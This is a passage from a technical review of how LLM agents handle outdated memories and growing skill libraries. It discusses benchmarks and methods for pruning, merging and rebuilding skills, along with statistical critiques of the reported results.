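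A rule-based detector for stale memories raised the agent's score after the change by 0.027 (interval 0.015 to 0.040) across 68 sites where the rules had changed. The detector never triggered on sites where the rules stayed the same, so scores there were identical.

The improvement is small, but it is more direct evidence of harmful persistence than EvoPathBench provides, because the two versions of the agent differ only in how they treat old memories. However, further analysis in *CRAFT* doesn't support blaming stale memories for every error after the change. The old and new rules also permit some of the same actions, so an agent can succeed after a change without learning the new rule.

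### Corrections from a user

The agents in these tests had to discover that a rule had changed. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sets an easier problem, because someone gives the agent the correction. It covers personal assistants that keep notes, skills and records between sessions. Seven of its 26 groups of tasks are about updates. In one, a note changes the date of a software release freeze from 14 June to 16 June, and a later session requires the new date without restating it. Every session starts with an empty context, so the agent can know the new date only if it saved it.

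Xue and colleagues ran each test with and without access to the saved material. With the Hermes agent, access raised all seven models' scores on the update tasks by 0.12 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. GLM-5.1 gained the most, rising from 0.53 to 0.90. So agents can often use a correction they receive directly.

The software around the model mattered about as much as the model itself. When two agents, nanobot and Agent-Zero, both ran MiniMax-M2.7, access to saved material raised nanobot's update score by 0.37 and lowered Agent-Zero's by 0.13.

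A low score on these tasks doesn't necessarily mean that the agent clung to the old rule. In one published failure, on a question about the release date, Hermes gave neither the old date nor the corrected one and suggested asking the people in charge of the release. It had lost the correction but hadn't acted on the old date. Xue and colleagues also describe sessions in which Hermes read an older file and gave an answer that the user had already corrected, so the old information did persist. The comparison with an agent that has no saved material can't separate these two failures. Separating them would require counting how often the agent used the old value.

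Xue and colleagues modified Hermes to fix both problems. Their version, Hermes+, labels each saved fact with its current and former values, shows the model only the current one, and overwrites outdated entries at the end of a session. With MiniMax-M2.7, the gain on update tasks rose from 0.12 to 0.24. On the tasks with corrected facts, the result went from a loss of 0.08 to a gain of 0.49.

The effect was mixed on the two groups of tasks that required changing part of a saved procedure. One group improved, and the other went from a gain of 0.02 to a loss of 0.13. An agent can simply replace a date, but correcting a procedure may require changing one step and keeping nine others. The gain on update tasks also varied more for Hermes+ across its three runs (standard deviation 0.09) than for Hermes (0.01). When Xue and colleagues tried five models, the update gain rose for three and fell slightly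 for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Old rules that still apply somewhere

Overwriting a stored rule is right only if the old rule no longer holds anywhere. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvoArena* that a company may introduce a new permission rule in one software release while an older release still follows the previous rule. An agent that keeps only the latest version will then make mistakes on the older release. They call this "state collapse". It is the opposite of entrenchment, because the agent has dropped a rule it still needs.

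EvoArena consists of chains of related tasks whose conditions change from one version to the next. In one chain of command-line tasks, the agent always has to publish the same web page, but the deployment method, file path, permissions and branch policy change. Other chains follow the development of real software projects or a user's changing preferences, such as those of someone who gives up hard hikes after an injury and later takes up gentle walks.

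Xu and colleagues report step accuracy (the share of individual tasks the agent solves) and chain accuracy. For the command-line tasks, a chain counts as correct only if the agent solves every version. GPT-5.5 had a step accuracy of 62.8% and a chain accuracy of 31.8%.

Any imperfect agent would show a difference like this, so it doesn't by itself show a failure to adapt. An agent that solved each task independently with a probability of 62.8% would complete a chain of five about 10% of the time. GPT-5.5 did better than that, presumably because some chains are easier than others. It ran in Terminus 2, an agent that has no lasting memory, so its failures can't have come from a stored rule.

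Xu and colleagues developed EvoMem to prevent state collapse. When a memory changes, EvoMem records the old and new versions, the reason for the change and the evidence behind it. The agent normally uses the latest version but can look up the history when a task depends on an earlier state. EvoMem raised GPT-5.5's step accuracy on the command-line tasks to 65.1% and its chain accuracy to 45.5%. Averaged over the whole benchmark, step accuracy rose by 1.5 points and chain accuracy by 3.7 points.

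The comparison on command-line tasks doesn't isolate the value of keeping the history, because EvoMem also gave Terminus 2 a memory it previously lacked. A third version of the agent, with a memory that keeps only the latest state, would show how much of the gain comes from the history.

EvoArena also deliberately removes one source of path dependence. In the software chains, Xu and colleagues apply the correct change to the project after each task, whatever the agent wrote, so a poor solution to the first task can't make the second harder. This makes it easier to compare agents on each task, but it prevents the benchmark from measuring how an agent copes with the consequences of its own early code.

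### Keeping to a plan within one task

An agent can also fail to change course during a single task. Researchers have called such problems "strategy inertia" and "in-context locking". Suppose a household agent retrieves the advice to look for mugs in the cabinets. It finds none there but keeps reopening the same cabinets because the advice is still in its context. The stored advice may be sound, since most mugs are in cabinets, but the agent is wrong to keep following it after this kitchen has proved to be an exception.

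Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ADAMEM*, trace part of this rigidity to the common practice of searching memory only once, at the start of a task. Their agent can search again as the situation changes and write new guidance from records of past successes. It achieved relative improvements of up to 13% on ALFWorld and 11% on WebShop over agents with fixed guidance.

The agent's new guidance helps within a task but doesn't change its stored records, which Zhang and colleagues build in advance. An agent that abandons bad advice halfway through one task could retrieve the same records at the start of the next.

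Starting a new session shows whether an agent is stuck on something in its context or has an outdated rule in its library, because a new session should fix only the first problem. EvoPathBench and PAST-Bench both clear the working context between episodes, so any old rule that survives from one episode to the next does so through what the agent saved.

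## Trials of pruning, merging and rebuilding skill libraries

A better skill helps an agent only if the agent picks it over the older one. Voyager and many later agents add skills without removing any, so they have more and more to choose from. Several groups have measured how this growth affects performance, and others have tried to limit the harm by removing, merging or rewriting skills.

### When nothing leaves the library

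In *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, Song and Wei (2026) tested Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 on tasks from *SkillsBench* (2026). They kept the 38 task-model pairs in which the task's curated skill raised the pass rate by at least 4 points. The agent first worked with only the helpful skills, then with libraries of 52, 102 and 202 skills that included them. It saw the name and description of every skill and opened the full text of the ones it chose.

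Song and Wei split the drop in pass rate into two parts. Suppose an agent with only helpful skills opens one in 90% of runs and succeeds in 60% of those. In the other 10%, it opens nothing and succeeds 30% of the time, so its overall pass rate is 57%. With a large library, the agent opens only the right skill in 60% of runs and succeeds in 55% of those. It opens nothing in another 20% of runs, where it succeeds 30% of the time, and a wrong skill in the remaining 20%, where it succeeds 20% of the time. Its overall pass rate falls to 43%.

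If the agent's choices had stayed the same and only the success rates had changed, the loss would have been $0.9 \times (60 - 55) = 4.5$ points. Song and Wei call this part context overhead, because a longer list of skills may distract the agent even when it chooses well. The other 9.5 points, which they call skill shadowing, come from the change in what the agent opens. The table gives their results in percentage points, with some rounding.

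| Library size | Total drop | Skill shadowing | Context overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| 102 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| 202 | 21 | 14 | 7 |

In one task that involved counting coins in a Mario game, the agent opened the "video-frame-extraction" skill in all 26 runs instead of the skill known to help.

Song and Wei conclude that selection is the main problem and context overhead is small. The second conclusion is less certain, because the 95% interval for context overhead at 202 skills runs from −13 to 25 points, so it could be larger than the shadowing effect. The 4-point threshold may also have let in some tasks where the skill had only looked helpful by luck, which would exaggerate the drop. But all three libraries share the same starting point, so this can't explain why the drop grew from 8 to 21 points. In his review of skill evaluations, Zhang calls the experiment a conditional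 case study because it includes only tasks where the skills had already helped.

The measure of "shadowing" counts runs in which the agent picks no skill as well as runs in which it picks a wrong one. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills, with one right skill and the rest chosen at random. Most of the decline in performance came between 1 and 10 skills, and most failures in the larger libraries were runs without any skill call. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) also found that agents load fewer skills as libraries grow, and that they load wrong ones too rarely to explain the decline. Hiding the descriptions of irrelevant skills largely restored loading. An agent that stops opening skills also stops following its early ones, so library growth may weaken path dependence as well as performance.

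A crowded library can still be better than none. The Decoder reports that in a test by Liu et al., Claude Opus 4.6 passed 51.2% of tasks when it chose among curated skills, 43.5% when the researchers added distractors, and 35.4% with no skills.

### Large libraries and old skills

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaling Laws of Skills in LLM Agent Systems*, measured selection on a much larger scale, with 15 models, 1,141 real skills and over 3 million decisions. For every model, the accuracy of a single choice fell with the logarithm of the library size $N$:

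$$\text{accuracy} \approx a - b \ln N$$

Each doubling of the library therefore lowers selection accuracy by the same number of percentage points. An agent that chooses correctly 90% of the time with 50 skills and 80% with 100 would fall to 70% with 200. At first, agents confuse similar skills. In larger libraries, they also pick skills from unrelated families and choose very general "black-hole skills" for tasks that have little to do with them.

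*The Scaling Laws of Skills in LLM Agent Systems* also finds that errors compound when a task needs several skills. If each of three choices is 90% accurate, all three are correct only about 73% of the time. But after the agent carries out a step correctly, difficult later choices can become about four times as accurate. The Brief (2026), a site that summarises papers, reports that using these findings to optimise libraries raised scores from 49.3% to 61.6% on one benchmark and from 28.4% to 34.5% on another.

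An earlier experiment found a different curve. According to the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), accuracy was 96–98% with 16 to 32 skills, 92% with 64, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. Accuracy fell only slightly up to 64 skills, then by 14 points with each doubling. The experiment's paper, *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), attributes the decline to how easily an agent confuses its skills, so the size at which a library becomes too large probably varies.

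These experiments vary how many skills the agent has to choose from, not when each was added, so they don't show that agents favour older skills over newer ones. A black-hole skill could well be an early one, since Voyager's prompt asks for "generic and reusable" programs from the start, but a vague description would attract unrelated tasks just as easily whenever the agent wrote it. Age might matter if the agent lists its skills in the order it stored them and favours those near the top. A researcher could test this by putting a better and a worse procedure for the same job in the library and counting how often the agent picks each when the better one is older and when it is newer.

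### Retiring skills by their results

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Library Drift*, argue that a library that grows unchecked can leave an agent worse off than having no library at all. Their system, Ratchet, scores each skill by its results:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{\text{successes} - \text{failures}}{\text{uses}}$$

Ratchet retires a skill that has had at least 100 uses and scores −0.10 or less, which means a success rate of 45% or lower. It also limits the library to 50 active skills and removes the lowest-scoring one if a new skill would exceed that limit.

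Zhang and colleagues tested Ratchet on 100 short programming problems that Claude Opus 4.7 doesn't reliably solve. They used 60 for learning and held out the other 40. They ran each version three times, for 100 rounds each time. The table gives the gain in pass rate on the held-out problems from the first ten rounds to the last ten, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Version | Gain (points) | Standard deviation | Active skills at the end |
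|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.8 | 1.8 | 50 |
| Skills written but never used | 0.2 | 0.5 | 42 |
| Harsher retirement | −1.9 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Limit of 100 skills | 31.7 | 11.0 | 100 |
| No guide for writing skills | 18.7 | 3.6 | 50 |

The harsher rule retired a skill after 20 uses if it had succeeded in half of them or fewer. The library shrank to two skills and the whole gain disappeared. Zhang and colleagues describe the 1.9-point drop as active harm, but it amounts to less than one of the 40 held-out problems. If the true change were zero, three runs would still give an average change this large or larger relative to the spread between runs, in either direction, about 11% of the time.

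They attribute the collapse to judging skills on too little evidence. The stricter rule's threshold may have done as much damage. Claude solved about 26% of these problems without a skill, so a skill that raised its success rate to 45% would be very valuable. But such a skill has a 75% chance of succeeding at most 10 times in its first 20 uses, in which case the stricter rule would retire it. Even the standard rule would probably retire a skill that raised success from 26% to 40%. Comparing each skill's results with the agent's results without it would avoid this mistake.

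Doubling the size limit barely changed the average gain but made it vary much more between runs, from 17.2 to 44.0 points. The paper attributes this to "luck-of-synthesis-order", the order in which the system happened to write its skills, which would be path dependence. If both versions were equally variable, the one with the higher limit would look this much more variable in only about 3% of three-run comparisons. But the higher limit was one of eight variations, and the runs also differed by chance in ways other than order. Showing that order was responsible would require controlling it.

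Zhang and colleagues didn't test a library that lacked both retirement and a size limit, so their experiment can't show the effect of unchecked growth. They also measured only average success. The standard version retired many skills, an average of 89 per run, but that count doesn't show whether better skills replaced early ones.

### Rewriting, merging and repairing

A skill that often fails may contain a good method with one bad step. *SkillBrew* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared removing skills with rewriting them. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, played ALFWorld, and GPT-5.4 edited its skill library between rounds. Success was 47.0% when GPT-5.4 could only add skills, 48.3% when it could also remove them, 53.5% when it could add and rewrite them, and 59.0% when it could do all three. Adding removal to the add-only condition gained about two of the 134 test games, which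 could easily be luck.

SkillBrew tests a skill by replaying tasks without it and comparing the results. GPT-5.4 then marks the skill to keep, rewrite or remove, and drafts several new versions of the library. SkillBrew tests these versions and the current library on separate tasks. It first compares their usefulness, the average benefit shown in the replays. Among the versions close to the most useful, it prefers those with more diversity and better coverage.

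The diversity score falls when skills have similar embeddings. For a library of two skills with a cosine similarity of $c$ (1 means their embeddings point in the same direction), it is approximately

$$\sqrt{1 - c^2}$$

The score is 1 for unrelated skills and 0.44 for skills with a similarity of 0.9. Coverage is higher when searches find enough relevant skills and when few skills go unused.

Choosing by usefulness alone gave a success rate of 45.8%, slightly worse than never removing or rewriting anything. Adding diversity raised it to 51.4%, adding coverage instead raised it to 52.6%, and using all three gave 59.0%. Usefulness alone may have done poorly partly because of how SkillBrew measures it. If the agent retrieves two copies of an excellent skill, removing either one changes nothing because the other is still there, so both look useless.

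SkillBrew could replace an early skill with a better one, since it compares whole libraries. But it protects skills marked "keep", and a skill can get that mark if the agent does better with it than without it. If the agent succeeds 40% of the time without a skill and 60% with it, the skill would probably stay, even if another method would succeed 90% of the time. Hu and colleagues report average success but not what happened to early strategies, and they note that their method assumes a fairly static mix of tasks.

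*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) maintains a library using fixed rules that need almost no model calls. It merges redundant skills, repairs those that fail often, and adds missing checks on skills' output. It also adds converters where one skill's output doesn't fit the next skill's input. It retires a skill with low utility only if the library contains a duplicate. A poor early skill will therefore stay if it is the only one for its job, although SkillOps may repair it.

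SkillOps also tries to catch problems that spread from one skill to the skills that depend on it. It updates each skill's risk score $R$ using its own risk, $R_{\text{own}}$, and the highest risk among the skills it depends on:

$$R = (1 - \alpha)\,R_{\text{own}} + \alpha \max R_{\text{upstream}}$$

If the smelting program from the earlier pseudocode has a risk of 0.8, the pickaxe program has a risk of 0.1 by itself, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, then the pickaxe program's new score is 0.45. The score of the diamond program, which calls the pickaxe program, would rise from 0.1 to 0.275. A high score can lead SkillOps to add a check before anything has gone wrong.

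On ALFWorld, leaving out this calculation lowered success only from 79.5% to 79.0%, or about one task in 185. Song and colleagues say the calculation doesn't currently improve success because their planner doesn't consult the added checks when it chooses skills. Leaving out library maintenance altogether lowered success to 71.9%. When the team gave the cleaned library to seven other agents, the gains were smaller, from 0 to 2.9 points.

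The test couldn't have shown an agent replacing an early strategy with a better one. A plan passed only if it exactly matched the benchmark's reference sequence of steps, so a shorter route to the same result would have failed. To make libraries of more than 229 skills, Song and colleagues also added deliberately damaged copies of existing skills, which are more like clutter than like a working method that an agent adopted too early.

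### Undoing edits and freezing the library

*EASE* uses a trained model as a curator. After each task, the curator can add, modify or delete skills, and it receives a summary of how the agent behaved on its last 16 tasks. The table compares EASE with two versions of SkillOS, an earlier curator, with Qwen3-8B as the agent playing ALFWorld.

| Curator | Average library size | Success (%) | Benefit of an edit (points) |
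|---|---|---|---|
| SkillOS, untrained | 85 | 43.2 | 0.5 |
| SkillOS, trained for this agent | 60 | 50.0 | 1.5 |
| EASE | 35 | 55.0 | 3.0 |

The sizes are averages over the run, not final counts. Training rewards the curator for keeping the library compact, so the small size is partly by design. It doesn't follow that the agent does better because its library is smaller.

The last column comes from an experiment in which the agent attempts a task twice, once with the current library and once with a copy in which one edit has been undone. If the edit added a skill, for example, the copy lacks it. With 200 pairs of attempts for each curator, the benefits of 3.0, 1.5 and 0.5 points amount to only six, three and one extra successes. If the agent solved about half of the tasks and the two attempts were independent, chance alone would give each figure a standard deviation of 5 points. The experiment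 also averages over all kinds of edits, so it can't show whether changes to early skills were especially useful.

Another experiment in the paper comes closer to testing whether an early library holds an agent back. After 64 tasks, the agent continued from two copies of the same library and history. The curator kept editing one copy of the library, while the other stayed frozen. Over the next 70 tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded 58.0% of the time with continued editing and 52.1% with the frozen library. The success rates were 72.3% and 68.6% for the larger Qwen3-32B, and 75.2% and 72.8% for GPT-OSS-120B.

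All three models did better when editing continued, although the largest gap was only about four tasks. Much of the benefit may have come from adding skills for new situations rather than revising the early ones. A third copy, in which the curator could add skills but not change or delete the early ones, would test this. If it did as well as the fully editable copy, revising the early skills would have made little difference.

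### Proven skills and room for alternatives

New skills have little chance to build a record of success in a library that keeps only proven ones. Under a size limit like Ratchet's, a new skill that fails on its first use has the worst possible score, −1, and could be the next one removed unless the system protects it. But protecting every new skill would push out old ones that work. A skill for hard tasks can also score lower than a skill for easy ones, even when it helps more.

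Whether an alternative skill is worth testing depends on how often the agent will need it. Suppose an agent has a skill that succeeds 60% of the time. It writes a new skill for the same job, with a 20% chance that the new skill succeeds 90% of the time and an 80% chance that it succeeds 40% of the time. The agent tries the new skill on ten tasks and switches to it if at least eight succeed.

During the trial, the agent expects 5 successes instead of 6, so the test costs one success on average. A 90% skill passes the test 93% of the time, and a 40% skill passes about 1.2% of the time. The expected gain on each later task is therefore

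$$0.2 \times 0.93 \times 0.3 \;-\; 0.8 \times 0.012 \times 0.2 \approx 0.054$$

The agent recovers the resources used in the trial after about 19 more tasks of the same kind. The trial is therefore worth running for an agent that smelts iron every day, but an agent that will smelt iron only twice more should keep the skill it has. Keeping an inferior method can be sensible, even though it would look like entrenchment to someone who compared only the two success rates.

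The same problem limits retirement rules. Ratchet could wait for 100 uses because it repeated the same tasks for 100 rounds. In the main ALFWorld test of EASE, the agent attempted 134 tasks and retrieved up to five skills for each. With 35 skills, that averages at most 19 retrievals per skill, so a rule requiring 100 uses would hardly ever apply. A rule requiring 20 would apply more often but make more mistakes. Xiong and colleagues' deletion experiments suggest that mistakes would be most common when a language model judges the results.

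SkillBoost protects old results differently, with a check on earlier tasks that prevents one lucky result on a new task from changing the document on its own. The trading experiments showed that this check can also block a necessary update. Those experiments included a reversal of the rules, unlike the tests of Ratchet, SkillBrew, SkillOps and EASE, but they didn't establish that SkillBoost revises outdated rules.

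### Rebuilding for a new model

Developers who replace an agent's model must decide whether to keep the skill library the old model built. Hu and colleagues tested this by giving finished SkillBrew libraries to other models. The table shows the models' success rates on ALFWorld, in percent.

| Model playing | No library | Another model's library | Its own library |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.4 | 78.4 (from Qwen3-4B) | 88.1 |
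| Qwen3-4B | 38.8 | 53.7 (from GPT-4o) | 60.4 |

An inherited library was far better than none, but 7 to 10 points worse than one built for the model itself. The curators in *EASE* show a similar pattern. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, a SkillOS curator trained for that model reached 50.0%, while one trained for GPT-OSS-120B reached 41.1%.

A library can therefore retain the influence of a model that the agent no longer uses. Developers have good reason to keep it, because it works much better than an empty one and rebuilding it means replaying many tasks with and without each skill. They could also keep the old library and edit it based on the new model's results. Hu and colleagues compared only finished libraries, so it is unclear whether such edits would close the gap or preserve most of the old model's influence.
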